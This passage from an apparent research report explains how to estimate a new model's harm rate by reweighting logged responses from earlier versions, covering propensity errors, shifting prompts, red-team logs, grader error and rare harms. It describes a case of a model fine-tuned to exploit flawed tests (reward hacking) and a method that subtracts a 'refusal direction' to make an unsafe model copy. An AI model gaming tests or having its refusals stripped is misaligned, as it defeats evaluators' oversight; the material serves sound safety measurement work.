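Numerical mismatch produces this kind of error. When two programs assign a token different probabilities, the one that assigns the higher probability is more likely to generate it, so the recomputed probabilities of logged tokens are too low on average. The gaps that Ke and colleagues measured add up to between 0.19 and 0.37 nats over 500 tokens. A typical logged response would then have a propensity 17% to 31% too low and a weight 1.2 to 1.45 times its correct value. If the errors are roughly normal, individual weights would also vary by a factor of about 2 in either direction.

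An error of 20% to 45% may be tolerable if a developer only wants to know the harm rate to within a factor of 2. But the measurements come from small models solving mathematics problems, with the correct weights and prompt. The wrong system prompt can change token probabilities by far more than rounding does.

### Hidden reasoning

Many models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and the log may hold only the answer. Write r for the reasoning. The propensity of the answer is then

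π_k(y|x) = Σ_r π_k(r|x) · π_k(y|x, r)

The sum covers every chain of reasoning that could have led to that answer, and no one can compute it exactly. The analyst could have the old version generate some new chains and average the answer's probability after each one. Suppose one chain in 1,000 leads towards a particular harmful answer and gives it a probability of 10^-20, while all the others give it 10^-60. The true propensity is about 10^-23. With 100 new chains, there is a 90% chance that none leads towards the harmful answer. The estimated propensity would then be 10^-60, which would make the weight 10^37 times too large.

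If the log includes the reasoning, the analyst doesn't need the sum. The joint weight is

w(x, r, y) = π(r, y|x) / π_avg(r, y|x)

The harm label depends only on the answer, so averaging w·h over the log still gives the candidate's harm rate. Overlap is poorer, however, because the loggers must have been reasonably likely to produce the candidate's reasoning as well as its answers. The correct weight for an answer alone is the average of the joint weights (those for reasoning and answer together) over all the reasoning that could have come with that answer. The joint weights vary around this average, so using them can only increase the variance.

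If the divergence is 0.02 nats per token, a 100-token answer contributes 2 nats and 5,000 tokens of reasoning add another 100. By the rule in the previous section, adding the reasoning raises the required number of logged responses from about 7 to more than 10^44. Numerical errors also grow with length, and over 5,000 tokens the gaps measured by Ke and colleagues would make a typical weight between 7 and 41 times too large.

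In *Advantage Matching*, Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) observe that the weight of a whole reasoning chain typically shrinks as the chain gets longer, because the current model usually gives each token a lower probability than the model that wrote it. They welcome this in training because it favours concise reasoning. In a harm estimate, however, harmful answers reached through long reasoning would usually get almost no weight, even if the candidate often reaches such answers through slightly different reasoning.

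### Estimating propensities from the logs

When nobody knows a logger's probabilities, the analyst can try to estimate them from its logged responses. If there are only a few possible responses, this can work better than using the true values. In the first section's three-response example, the logger gives harmful instructions 10% of the time and the candidate 2%. Suppose a log of 1,000 responses contains 120 harmful ones instead of the expected 100. With the true propensity of 0.1, each harmful response has a weight of 0.2, and the estimated harm rate is 2.4%. With the estimated propensity of 0.12, each has a weight of 0.167, and the estimated harm rate is exactly 2%. The excess of harmful responses raises the estimated propensity by the same proportion, which lowers the weights enough to cancel the excess.

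This works because the same prompt and the same three responses appear many times. In a log of open conversation, nearly every prompt and response appears only once. The observed frequency of a response given its prompt is then 1, so the weight becomes π(y|x)/1, which is the candidate's propensity. For a 500-token response, that may be around 10^-100, so the estimated harm rate is practically zero whatever the candidate does.

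A model trained to imitate the log would avoid such extreme frequencies, but its errors would also multiply from token to token. A difference of 0.01 nats per token is very small by ordinary standards, but over 500 tokens it adds up to 5 nats, which changes the probability of the text by a factor of 148. A developer with only a few harmful examples has no reason to expect even that accuracy on harmful text.

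Estimating missing records is more promising when they have few possible values. Agarwal and colleagues mention an earlier proposal to estimate the probability that each policy was in place when system changes were outside the operator's full control. Similarly, a developer who has lost a router's settings but knows which model answered each prompt could estimate how likely the router was to choose each model. With three models, there are only three options to predict, and the developer can still calculate the text probabilities from the models.

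### One wrong logger affects every weight

Under the naive rule, a faulty propensity for version B affects only the responses in B's log. In the pooled mixture, it affects the weight of every response, including those that A wrote. How much depends on B's part of the mixture for that response:

relative change in π_avg ≈ (α_k π_k / π_avg) × relative error in π_k

In the earlier example, the riskier version A gives the harmful instructions with probability 0.10 and the safer version B with probability 0.001. Each supplies half the log, and the candidate's true harm rate is 2%. A contributes 99% of the mixture's probability of a harmful response. If A's propensity is underestimated by a factor of 1.65, the estimated harm rate rises to 3.3%, whereas the same error in B's propensity raises it by less than a hundredth of a percentage point.

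Large errors in the other direction are more dangerous. Suppose B was safe only because its system prompt told it to refuse, and the analyst rescores the logs without that prompt. B's propensity for the harmful instructions then appears to be 0.10. This raises the pooled mixture from 0.0505 to 0.10 and lowers the weight of every harmful response from 0.396 to 0.2. The estimate falls to 1%, half the candidate's true harm rate, even though nearly all the harmful responses came from A, whose propensities are correct.

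If one version's propensity is too low, the correct propensities for the other versions keep the mixture from falling too far, provided those versions cover the response. They don't give the same protection against a propensity that is too high. A developer who isn't sure about an old version's system prompt may do better to drop its log.

### Checks on the weights

With correct propensities and full support, the average importance weight over all logged responses should be 1. An average far from 1 shows that there is a problem but doesn't identify the cause. In the previous section, exact weights averaged almost zero because the log was too small for the divergence.

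An average weight close to 1 is weak evidence that a harm rate estimate is accurate. If the candidate's harm rate is 1 in 10,000, its harmful responses contribute only 0.0001 to the average weight. If all of their weights were ten times too large, the average would rise from 1 to only 1.0009. The check also can't detect a wrong numerator, such as the candidate's probabilities under the wrong system prompt. When the denominators are correct, any set of probabilities that adds up to 1 gives an average weight of 1. In Yu and colleagues' measurements, the average ratio of recomputed to recorded token probabilities was 1.0000 for both models for the same reason, despite the large errors in the mixture-of-experts model.

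Logarithms are more informative. Yu and colleagues found a software fault because the median log-ratio between recomputed and recorded probabilities was far from zero. The fault let the model read text from neighbouring responses while scoring. But positive and negative errors can cancel in an average of log-ratios, as *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* warns. A developer with recorded probabilities should therefore also compare the totals for whole responses, and check the harmful responses separately.

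Another check treats an old version as the candidate and compares the estimate with its known harm rate. The check can't detect wrong propensities if it uses only that version's own log and the same recomputed propensity appears in the numerator and the denominator, because every weight is then 1. Using the pooled log can reveal these errors. In the example with the missing system prompt, the pooled estimate for version B would be about 5%, but only 0.1% of the responses in its own log are harmful. Leaving B's log out of the pool makes the test stricter, because the estimate then depends entirely on the other versions' responses.

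This check misses errors that all the old versions share but the candidate doesn't. Suppose rescoring on new hardware makes every old version's propensity for long harmful responses 1.65 times too low, while the candidate's propensity is correct because it will run on that hardware. The error cancels whenever an old version stands in for the candidate, so every test passes, but the real candidate's estimate is 1.65 times too high. Noise can also hide small errors. A version with ten harmful responses in its log has a harm rate known only to within about 32%, so the test could easily miss the 20% to 45% error that ordinary rounding differences might cause.

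## Whether prompts and harm labels stay the same across versions

Even with exact propensities, the proof that the balance heuristic is unbiased assumes that every log draws its prompts independently from one fixed population and that the payoff (here the harm label) depends only on the prompt and the response. Agarwal and colleagues state both assumptions, and Huh and Seo keep them for their newer estimator. But a company's users change from one version to the next, and its graders and definition of harm can change too. Jung and Bellot (2024), in *Efficient Policy Evaluation Across Multiple Different Experimental Datasets*, point out that real data often violate the assumption of a single distribution.

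### The correct weight when prompts differ

Write p_k(x) for the probability of prompt x in version k's traffic and p(x) for its probability in the traffic the candidate will receive. The correct balanced weight is then a ratio of joint probabilities of prompt and response:

w(x, y) = p(x) π(y|x) / Σ_k α_k p_k(x) π_k(y|x)

If every p_k equals p, the prompt probabilities cancel and leave π/π_avg. Otherwise the weight splits into two factors:

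w(x, y) = [p(x) / p_avg(x)] · [π(y|x) / Σ_k α_k(x) π_k(y|x)]

Here p_avg(x) = Σ_k α_k p_k(x) is the prompt's probability in the pooled logs, and α_k(x) = α_k p_k(x) / p_avg(x) is the share of that prompt's logged responses that came from version k. The ratio of prompt probabilities corrects for prompts that have become more or less common. The other factor replaces each version's overall share with its share for that prompt.

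The developer can compute π and π_k by running the models, but no model generated the users' prompts, so p and p_k are unknown. Kato, Uehara and Yasui (2020) use the single-log form of this weight in *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for External Validity under a Covariate Shift*, and note that without the prompt ratio the standard estimators don't converge to the right answer. That ratio is unknown even in a randomised trial, where the experimenter sets every action's probability.

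### A topic that grew between versions

Suppose only chemistry prompts ever lead to harm, and that chemistry grew from 10% of version A's traffic to 30% of version B's. The candidate will receive the same mix as B. On chemistry prompts, the three models have the propensities from the earlier example:

| | Version A | Version B | Candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of prompts about chemistry | 10% | 30% | 30% |
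| Propensity for harmful instructions on a chemistry prompt | 0.10 | 0.001 | 0.02 |
| Logged responses | 100,000 | 100,000 | none |
| Expected harmful responses in the log | 1,000 | 30 | none |

The candidate's true harm rate is 30% of 2%, or 0.6%. The balance heuristic gives each harmful response its usual weight of 0.02/0.0505, or 0.396, so the estimate is 1,030 × 0.396 / 200,000, or about 0.2%. This is a third of the true rate, even though every response propensity is exact. A larger log would make the analyst more confident in the estimate without correcting the error.

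The increase in chemistry prompts explains only part of the error. If 20% of the candidate's prompts were about chemistry, as in the pool, its true harm rate would be 0.4%, still twice the estimate. The rest of the error comes from the denominator, 0.0505, which treats A and B as if they had answered equal numbers of chemistry prompts. In that case, the 40,000 chemistry prompts in the pool would have produced 2,020 harmful responses. They produced only 1,030 because B, the safer version, answered three quarters of them. The correct denominator is 0.25 × 0.10 + 0.75 × 0.001, or 0.02575. With a prompt ratio of 30/20, this gives a weight of 1.165 and an estimate of 0.6%.

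Naive pooling avoids the error in the denominator because it compares each response only with the version that produced it. On average, it gives 0.2% from A's log and 0.6% from B's, or 0.4% overall, the candidate's correct rate for the pooled mix of prompts. The balance heuristic has lower variance but is more prone to error when versions served different users.

The average weight is a weak check for this problem. If A, B and the candidate answer all other prompts the same way, the average balanced weight is less than 1% above 1, and small errors in the propensities could also produce that gap. Under naive pooling, the expected average is exactly 1 for any mix of prompts.

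### Reweighting by topic or time

The simplest repair is to estimate the harm rate separately for each topic and then combine the results according to current traffic:

R̂_topic = Σ_g s_g R̂_g

where s_g is topic g's share of current prompts and R̂_g is the balanced estimate from that topic's responses, with the version shares counted within the topic. In the example, R̂_g for chemistry is 2% and s_g is 30%, so the estimate is 0.6%. The developer needs only a recent sample of prompts to find s_g.

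Weighting by topic works if the mix of prompts within each topic stays the same. Suppose chemistry makes up 30% of prompts and accounts for all the harm. One chemistry prompt in ten asks about something dangerous, and the candidate answers 20% of those harmfully, so the overall harm rate is 0.6%. If dangerous prompts double to two in ten after the logs end, the true rate doubles to 1.2%, but the topic-weighted estimate stays at 0.6%. Narrower topics reduce this error but leave fewer harmful cases in each. Reweighting can't help with a topic that is missing from the logs, such as questions about a tool that only the candidate has.

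Instead of choosing topics, the analyst can estimate the prompt ratio directly, for example by training a classifier to distinguish logged prompts from current ones and converting its odds into a ratio. *Triply Robust Off-Policy Evaluation* (2019) warns that estimating such ratios can be very hard when the data have many dimensions. Prompts that contain a long conversation or a whole code file are an extreme case of such data. Ordinary off-policy evaluation does not need this ratio because it treats the distribution of contexts, here the prompts, as fixed.

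Kato and colleagues therefore use a doubly robust estimator like that of Kallus and colleagues, but average the reward model's harm predictions over a sample of current prompts. The estimate converges to the true harm rate if either the weights or the reward model is correct. Because the weights now include an estimated prompt ratio, knowing the propensities exactly no longer guarantees convergence when the reward model is wrong.

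The mix of prompts can also change over time. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes Pinterest's daily estimates of how often users see content that breaks its rules. In many policy areas, labelling quality and changes in the mix of topics cause more of the day-to-day variation in these estimates than sampling error does.

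*Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for the Future under Non-Stationarity* (Shimizu, Narita and colleagues, 2025) uses calendar patterns to predict a policy's future value. Its estimator applies importance weights only to observations that share a feature with the target date, such as the day of the week or the season, and divides by how common that feature is in the log. A reward model estimates the effects that the feature doesn't capture. Some bias remains if rewards differ between dates that share the feature and the model fails to predict the difference.

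Matching on weekends is practical because every version served users on weekends, but matching on seasons often isn't. If each version ran for a few months, only one may have served users last December, and an estimate for next December would then rest on that version's log alone. Shimizu and colleagues also discuss a method that estimates the policy's value in each past period and extends the trend. With five versions, the trend would have only five points, and they find that such regressions can be badly biased.

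Both repairs start from the most recent traffic and assume that releasing the new model won't change that traffic. In the largest misses among Williams and colleagues' forecasts for GPT-5.4, errors from this assumption mattered less than how realistic the test environment was.

### Conversations that the old version helped to write

After the first response in a conversation, each prompt includes text that the old model wrote. *The Prompt Is Not the Query* (2026) notes that an assistant's answer can influence how the user words later messages, and that the length of a conversation depends on the model's behaviour as well as the user's. The population of prompts therefore differs between versions' logs, even if the same people opened their conversations with the same requests.

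Write H_t for everything that precedes response t, including the user's latest message. The analyst can weight a whole conversation:

W = Π_t π(y_t|H_t) / Σ_k α_k Π_t π_k(y_t|H_t)

If users react to the same text in the same way whichever version wrote it, the probabilities of their messages cancel. If conversations also open with the same requests across versions, the result is the harm rate in conversations where the candidate would write every reply.

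Alternatively, the analyst can take the earlier conversation as given and weight only the next response by π(y_t|H_t) / π_k(y_t|H_t). This estimates how often the candidate would respond harmfully if it continued conversations that the old versions started.

The two rates can differ widely. Suppose users make a borderline request, which the old version partly answers 10% of the time and the candidate 40%. Otherwise the model refuses and the conversation ends. After a partial answer, the user asks for details, and both versions respond harmfully 20% of the time. The log therefore contains harm in 2% of conversations. Weighting each harmful conversation by all its responses gives a weight of (0.4/0.1) × (0.2/0.2), or 4, and an estimate of 8%, which is the candidate's true rate. Weighting by the last response alone gives a weight of 1 and an estimate of 2%, because it doesn't adjust for how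 much more often the candidate partly answers the first request.

However, whole-conversation weights are nearly always unusable. Ten responses of 300 tokens each, with a divergence of 0.02 nats per token, add up to 60 nats, which requires about 10^26 logged conversations under the exp(KL) rule. A single response has 6 nats and requires about 400. According to the survey *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (2026), this is why researchers now define the ratio per response, per turn or per token. The survey lists as an open problem what a turn-level ratio can still identify when user behavior is unknown.

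*Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) evaluates each turn given its context and doesn't claim an unbiased estimate of a policy's long-run value. Williams and colleagues also work one turn at a time when they generate new responses. They say this single-turn approximation may miss how users and the model adapt to each other, but simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their estimates in preliminary experiments. This result is somewhat reassuring for successive releases of one chat product, but less so for a candidate that responds in a very different style.

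Text from an old version can also change what the candidate does next. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, gave five models tasks in instalments, then replayed the recorded user messages with every earlier response replaced by "Acknowledged". Final scores rose by an average of 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1, across 2,973 conversations. The researchers also replaced one response at a time in 237 conversations where splitting the task into instalments had hurt performance. In 63.7% of these conversations, at least one replacement improved the final result, although most replacements made no difference. The study measured task performance rather than harm, and it kept the user messages fixed, so the results leave out any change in what users would have said.

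Pooling also helps less in long conversations. The balance heuristic requires α_k(H_t), version k's share of the responses to the exact conversation so far. If the earlier responses contain 1,000 tokens and the versions diverge by 0.02 nats per token, the text is typically e^20, or about 500 million, times as likely under the version that wrote it as under another. That version's share is then practically 1, so the balanced weight is practically the same as the naive one. Using the overall shares instead repeats the chemistry error. Pooling is most useful for opening responses, before the versions' conversations have diverged.

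### Logs from red-teaming

In red-teaming, people or other models try to make a system misbehave. The prompts in a red-teaming log depend on the tested version far more than ordinary users' prompts do, because testers keep using the approaches that work on that version and replace those that fail.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that an attack success rate means something only relative to a threat model, which states what counts as success, which goals the attackers have and under what conditions they work. Those conditions include whether the testers developed their attacks on the system being measured or transferred them from another. In the notation used here, the rate that matters for a determined attacker is

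R_attack(π) = E_{x~a(π)} Σ_y π(y|x) h(x, y)

where a(π) is the distribution of prompts that testers would arrive at after working on the candidate. Old logs contain prompts from a(π_k). Reweighting the responses can correct for the change from π_k to π inside the sum, but the prompts are still the ones that testers aimed at version k.

Suppose testers found 100 prompts that version 4 answered harmfully half the time, and the company then trained the candidate to refuse them. A good reweighted estimate of the candidate's harm rate might be 1%, which would be correct for those 100 prompts. But testers given a week with the candidate might find another 100 prompts that it answers harmfully half the time, and no one could learn that from the old log.

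The estimate also depends on how the testers decide when to stop and which attempts they save. Suppose that, for one prompt, the logger gives a harmful response with probability 0.10 and the candidate with probability 0.02. If the testers save every attempt, about a tenth of the logged responses are harmful, each with a weight of 0.2, and the estimate is about 2%. If they save only the harmful responses, every logged response counts as harmful with that same weight, and the estimate is 20%.

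If testers repeat each prompt until it succeeds, even a complete log overrepresents prompts that rarely work. A prompt that works half the time takes two attempts on average, while one that works 1% of the time takes 100. The average success rate of the two prompts is 25.5%, but only about 2% of the logged attempts succeed, because nearly all the attempts use the second prompt.

The reported rate also depends on the number of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a published comparison of 89% against 31%. The 89% counted a request as successful if the best of 392 responses was harmful, while the 31% came from one response per request. A request with a 1% chance of a harmful response has a 98% chance of producing at least one in 392 tries. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* found that the highest risk among a set of queries rose with the number of queries, following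 a power law. Its forecasts from small tests (900 queries, for example) to tests orders of magnitude larger were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. A version tested for a month therefore tends to have riskier prompts in its log than one tested for a week, even if the two are equally safe.

Red-team logs should stay out of a pool meant to represent ordinary traffic. For example, the candidate model might respond harmfully to 5% of red-team prompts and 1 in 10,000 ordinary prompts. If red-team prompts made up 1% of the pool, the combined estimate would be about six times the rate on ordinary prompts. The old attacks are still useful as a separate check for whether earlier failures have returned.

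### Changed policies and graders

If each log keeps the labels it received at the time, version k's responses have their own label function h_k. The balanced estimate then converges to

E_x Σ_y π(y|x) Σ_k [α_k π_k(y|x) / π_avg(y|x)] h_k(x, y)

The version most likely to have written a response has the most influence over which definition of harm applies to it. In the original example with equal logs and identical prompts, version A wrote 99% of the harmful responses. If A's graders used a narrower policy that covered only half of what now counts as harmful, the estimate would be about 1% instead of 2%, even though the new policy applies to the candidate and B's graders use it.

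Small changes in a definition can matter this much because many cases are borderline. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed ten supposedly harmful prompts about political activities from a published test. They judged that answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, answering two would clearly be acceptable, and the other seven were borderline. A strict grader and a lenient one could therefore report very different rates, and both could defend their labels.

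A label can also change when the facts change. An answer that correctly named a country's head of government in March may be false in November. The prompt then has to include the date for the label to depend only on x and y.

### False positives when harm is rare

One unchanged grader still makes mistakes. If it catches a share r of harmful responses and wrongly flags a share f of harmless ones, the measured rate is

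measured rate = r · R(π) + f · (1 − R(π))

Dobi and colleagues work out that when the true rate and f are both 0.1%, roughly half of all flagged items are false positives. For a harm rate of 1 in 10,000, the same grader is much worse. With r at 90%, a million responses from the candidate would give:

| | Responses | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100 | 90 |
| Harmless | 999,900 | 1,000 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 1,090 |

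The measured rate is 0.109%, eleven times the true rate, and 92% of the flagged responses are harmless. If training reduced the true rate tenfold, the measured rate would fall by only 7%.

Importance weights don't remove this error and can make it erratic. One false positive with a weight of 1,000 adds 0.1 percentage points, ten times the true rate, to an estimate from a million responses. Dobi and colleagues have experts review the flagged items that most influence an estimate before accepting a sudden rise as real.

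The standard correction, known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, solves the equation for the true rate:

R̂ = (measured rate − f) / (r − f)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies this correction to automated graders and estimates r and f from responses with trusted labels. When harm is rare, f must be estimated very precisely. In 10,000 harmless responses checked by people, the grader would wrongly flag about 10, give or take 3. That uncertainty alone gives the corrected rate a standard error of about 0.035 percentage points, which is 3.5 times the true rate. Reducing that error to a tenth of the true rate would take about 12 million checked responses.

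Having people check the 1,090 flagged responses takes much less work. If they remove all the false positives, the estimate becomes 0.009%, and the remaining error comes from the 10% of harm the grader missed. A low r is harder to notice. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch from a live transaction agent in which the automated grader flagged nothing but human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. Correcting a measured rate of zero cannot recover those defects, so people also need to read a random sample of the responses the grader passed.

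### Regrading every log

Applying one policy and one grader to all the old logs fixes the problem of changed labels. Williams and colleagues do this across releases, with a fixed grading prompt for each kind of misbehaviour. Dobi and colleagues record the version of every policy and prompt, keep the grading model fixed where they can, and relabel older data periodically. They report double-digit gaps in recall (the share r) between grading models, so changing only the grading model can shift a measured rate.

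The developer has to regrade the responses that earlier graders passed as well as those they flagged, because when a policy widens, most of the newly harmful responses are ones that had passed. Pinterest's system labels more than a million items a day, so regrading is feasible at scale. It is harder if the developer didn't keep everything the new grader needs. A false claim about tool use, for example, may look harmless without the record of what the tool returned.

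Using the same grader doesn't guarantee the same error rates for every version. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that both misbehave 50% of the time and a grader that is 80% accurate on each. Because the mix of false positives and false negatives differs between the systems, the measured rates are 46% and 60%. They also cite a case in which two graders often labelled one of Claude 2.1's safe behaviours as harmful but seldom made that mistake with other models.

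A grader's error rates on old responses may therefore not apply to the candidate. Landesberg and Narayan checked this by comparing calibrated scores with trusted ones for each model. The calibration held for three of their candidates, but for the deliberately unhelpful one, the trusted scores averaged 0.31 lower than the calibrated ones on a scale from 0 to 1. They recommend collecting a small sample of trusted labels for every new model, which for a candidate means generating responses and having people read them.

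## How many harmful cases the logs must contain

A developer with exact propensities, stable prompts and one reliable grader can still get a badly wrong estimate if the logs contain too few harmful responses, or lack a kind of harmful response that the candidate often gives.

### The variance when harm is rare

Write p for the candidate's harm rate R(π), w for the balanced weight π/π_avg, and w_h for the average weight of the candidate's own harmful responses. Treat the n logged responses as independent draws from the pool. Each contributes h·w to the estimate, and the average square of that contribution is

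E_x Σ_y π_avg(y|x) h(x, y) w(x, y)² = E_x Σ_y π(y|x) h(x, y) w(x, y) = p·w_h

One factor of w turns π_avg into π, so an average over the logs becomes an average over the candidate's responses. Subtracting the squared mean and dividing by n gives

Var(R̂_bal) = (p·w_h − p²) / n ≈ p·w_h / n

The p² term is negligible unless w_h is nearly as small as p. New responses from the candidate all have a weight of 1, so an estimate from n of them has a variance of about p/n, and n logged responses give about the same precision as n/w_h new ones. Pooled logs therefore give a more precise estimate than an equal number of new responses when w_h is below 1, which means that the old versions gave the candidate's harmful responses more often than the candidate does.

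The average in w_h is over the responses the candidate would write, so a harmful response that the candidate gives often and the old versions almost never gave can dominate w_h even if it never appears in the log.

The section on overlap expressed the same variance through q, the harm rate in the pooled logs, and χ², which grows as the weights of the harmful responses become unequal. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split it in the same way. For rare harm, their formula implies

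w_h = (p/q) · (1 + χ²)

(standard error / p)² ≈ (1 + χ²) / (nq)

The expected number of harmful responses in the logs is nq, so 100 harmful cases give a standard error of 10% of the harm rate at best, and 400 give 5%. Because χ² is never negative, logs can give a more precise estimate than the same number of new responses only if the old versions were harmful more often overall than the new model. Even then, they may not if the old versions' harmful responses were of a different kind.

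### Three logs and two harms

Suppose a company pools a million responses from three earlier versions of a model to estimate how often the new model will cause two kinds of harm. One is giving weapon instructions, which each round of training has made rarer. The other is falsely claiming to have run a test, which started with the new model's latest training.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Pooled logs | Candidate |
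|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logged responses | 500,000 | 300,000 | 200,000 | 1,000,000 | none |
| Rate of harm A | 10^-3 | 4 × 10^-4 | 2 × 10^-4 | 6.6 × 10^-4 | 10^-4 |
| Expected cases of harm A | 500 | 120 | 40 | 660 | none |
| Rate of harm B | 0 | 0 | 10^-6 | 2 × 10^-7 | 10^-4 |
| Expected cases of harm B | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | none |

If all responses of one type have the same weight, the weight for harm A is 1/6.6, or 0.15, and 660 cases give a standard error of 3.9%. Matching that precision would take about 6.6 million new responses from the candidate, so the old logs are excellent evidence about this harm.

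For harm B the weight is 10^-4 divided by 2 × 10^-7, or 500. The expected count is 0.2, so about 82% of such pools contain no case of harm B. In those pools, the estimate for both harms together is close to 10^-4, while the true rate is 2 × 10^-4. The analyst would calculate a standard error of 3.9% from the weights in the log, which puts the true rate 26 standard errors above the estimate, and would report a 95% interval of about 0.92 to 1.08 × 10^-4.

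About 16% of pools contain one case of harm B, which adds 5 × 10^-4 to the estimate and raises it to 6 × 10^-4, three times the true rate. If the company's limit for release were 1.5 × 10^-4, the candidate should fail, but it would pass about four times in five.

The variance formula gives the right answer here, but using it correctly requires already knowing about harm B. Half of the candidate's harmful responses have a weight of 0.15 and half have a weight of 500, so w_h is about 250. The true standard error is 2.2 × 10^-4, which is 57 times the reported one. The million logged responses therefore give an estimate only as precise as about 4,000 new ones would.

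None of the checks on the harmful weights would reveal this. In the typical pool, every harmful response has the same weight, so the χ² computed from the log is zero and the effective sample size of the harmful cases is about 660. Yang and colleagues note more generally that observed weights "cannot certify coverage of unobserved event paths". Their example is a toy distribution in which most samples miss the badly covered region, so the χ² calculated from them is far below its true value.

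Estimating each kind of harm separately would at least show the developer a zero for harm B, but only if somebody had already thought of harm B as a category. Measuring its rate to within 10% would take about 100 cases, and the developer would have had to log 100 million responses from version 3 to get them. More data from versions 1 and 2 would not improve the estimate.

### A case like harm B

The research group EleutherAI ran into this failure while trying to detect cheating early in a model's training. It fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on programming answers that exploit flaws in the tests, and saved copies during training. To estimate how often an early copy would cheat, the researchers started its reasoning with words from a second model they had trained to cheat. They weighted each successful exploit by how likely the early copy was to begin that way on its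 own.

The estimate for the earliest copy was 3 in a billion. Around 10,000 ordinary attempts, with no words supplied, gave a rate of 2.9 in 10,000, about 100,000 times as high. The measured rate is based on only two exploits, so it could easily be off by a factor of 2 or 3, but not by anything close to 100,000.

The supplied reasoning tended to announce an intention to exploit the test, but early in training most exploits looked accidental. In one of the next copies examined, 35 of 56 successful exploits followed reasoning that contained no word such as "exploit", "cheat" or "bypass". The second model almost never produced such innocent reasoning, so the samples missed the most common route to the harm. EleutherAI notes that the estimator is unbiased in theory but "in practice it is almost always an underestimate". Once cheating had become common, the estimates came within a factor of 4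 of the measured rates, though one estimated probability was 1.4, which is above the maximum possible value of 1.

### Unequal weights within one kind of harm

The 3.9% for harm A makes the method look better than it would in practice, because the responses in any real category of harm have unequal weights. Weapon instructions can differ in length, detail and wording, and the candidate will be more likely than the old versions to produce some of these texts.

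To see how quickly this matters, suppose that the logarithms of the weights are roughly normal, as in the earlier section on overlap. If the candidate's harmful responses diverge from the logged ones by D nats, then 1 + χ² is e^(2D):

| Divergence among harmful responses, in nats | 1 + χ² | Standard error with 660 cases | Cases needed for a standard error of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3.9% | 100 |
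| 0.5 | 2.7 | 6.4% | 270 |
| 1 | 7.4 | 11% | 740 |
| 2 | 55 | 29% | 5,500 |
| 3 | 403 | 78% | 40,000 |

At 0.02 nats per token, a 150-token answer has a divergence of 3 nats. In the lower rows, much of the standard error comes from a few responses with very large weights. A typical log lacks these responses, so its estimate falls below the true rate. A developer therefore needs about 100 harmful cases for short outputs that the old and new versions word similarly, but may need tens of thousands for outputs of a few paragraphs.

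### A log with no harmful cases

If a developer draws n new responses from the candidate model and finds no harm, the standard 95% upper confidence limit on its harm rate is about 3/n. A rate of 3/n would have produced at least one harmful response about 95% of the time. For a million responses, the limit is about 3 in a million.

A million logged responses without a harmful one support the same limit on q, the harm rate of the old versions. The candidate's rate is q multiplied by the average weight of the logged harmful responses, and a log without harmful responses offers no weights to average. Everything depends on a number that the developer can't observe:

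| Average weight of the harmful responses missing from the log | Upper limit on the candidate's harm rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3 in 1,000,000 |
| 500 | 1.5 in 1,000 |
| 22,000 | 6.6% |
| 333,000 or more | none |

The reweighted estimate is zero in every row, and so is the standard error calculated from the log. Adding a notional half case is a common remedy for zero counts, but it requires choosing a weight for that half case. The bounds on the pooled weight from the section on overlap can't provide one without a limit on how much more likely the candidate is than at least one old version to give each harmful response. The upper estimate built from clipped harmless weights remains valid but is too imprecise. If those weights have a standard deviation of 1, its standard error with a million responses is 0.1 percentage points, ten times a harm rate of 1 in 10,000.

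The developer would learn more from a few harmful responses generated by the candidate itself than from a log with no harmful cases, since the weights of those responses are direct evidence about w_h. If one of them has a weight of 500, the absence of harmful cases in the log should not reassure the developer.

### Samples designed for the purpose

The developer of a new model can't choose q and w_h, because they depend on what the old versions did. A researcher who can generate new samples can choose the sampling distribution. The ideal one would produce only harmful responses, in the same relative proportions as the tested model. Sampling from it would require having already solved the problem, but Angell and colleagues approximate it by making an unsafe copy of the tested model.

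They begin by recording the model's internal activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests. The difference between the two averages gives a "refusal direction", and subtracting part of the activations along it makes the model refuse less often. Subtracting more raises the rate of harm, but it also moves the copy further from the original and makes the weights less even. Two further adjustments pull the copy back:

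- Mixing: at each token, the sampler draws from a blend of the unsafe copy's probabilities and the original's, with a share a for the original.
- Switching: the unsafe copy writes the first t tokens and the original writes the rest. The later tokens then have a ratio of exactly 1, so the weight is a product over t tokens instead of the whole response.

Mixing two models at each token can produce much larger weights than mixing them by whole response, as the balance heuristic does. If a is one half, each token's ratio can be at most 2, but the product over 100 tokens can reach 2^100, or about 10^30. If the sampler instead chose one of the two models at random for each whole response, the mixture would give every text at least half of the original's probability, so no weight could exceed 2. A company's pooled logs are a mixture of this second kind, because each response came from a single version.

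The two mixtures also make different texts more likely. Suppose the original gives the two tokens of a response probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the unsafe copy gives them 0.1 and 0.9. Each model alone would produce the response 9% of the time, and so would a mixture of whole responses. Averaging the two models' probabilities at each token raises this to 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%. This can help if harmful responses tend to begin with text that is likely only under the unsafe copy and continue with text typical of the original.

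Angell and colleagues choose the steering strength, a and t, with a search that weights responses by a mixture of whole responses. They draw each trial response from one randomly chosen setting and weight it by the tested model's propensity divided by that of the whole ensemble of settings, q_rand. Under q_rand, a response's probability is an average over the settings, just as π_avg is an average over versions. The search then picks the setting that gives the weighted harmful responses the highest average log-probability. The final estimates use only that setting, so they involve no pooling.

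### What the steered samples achieved

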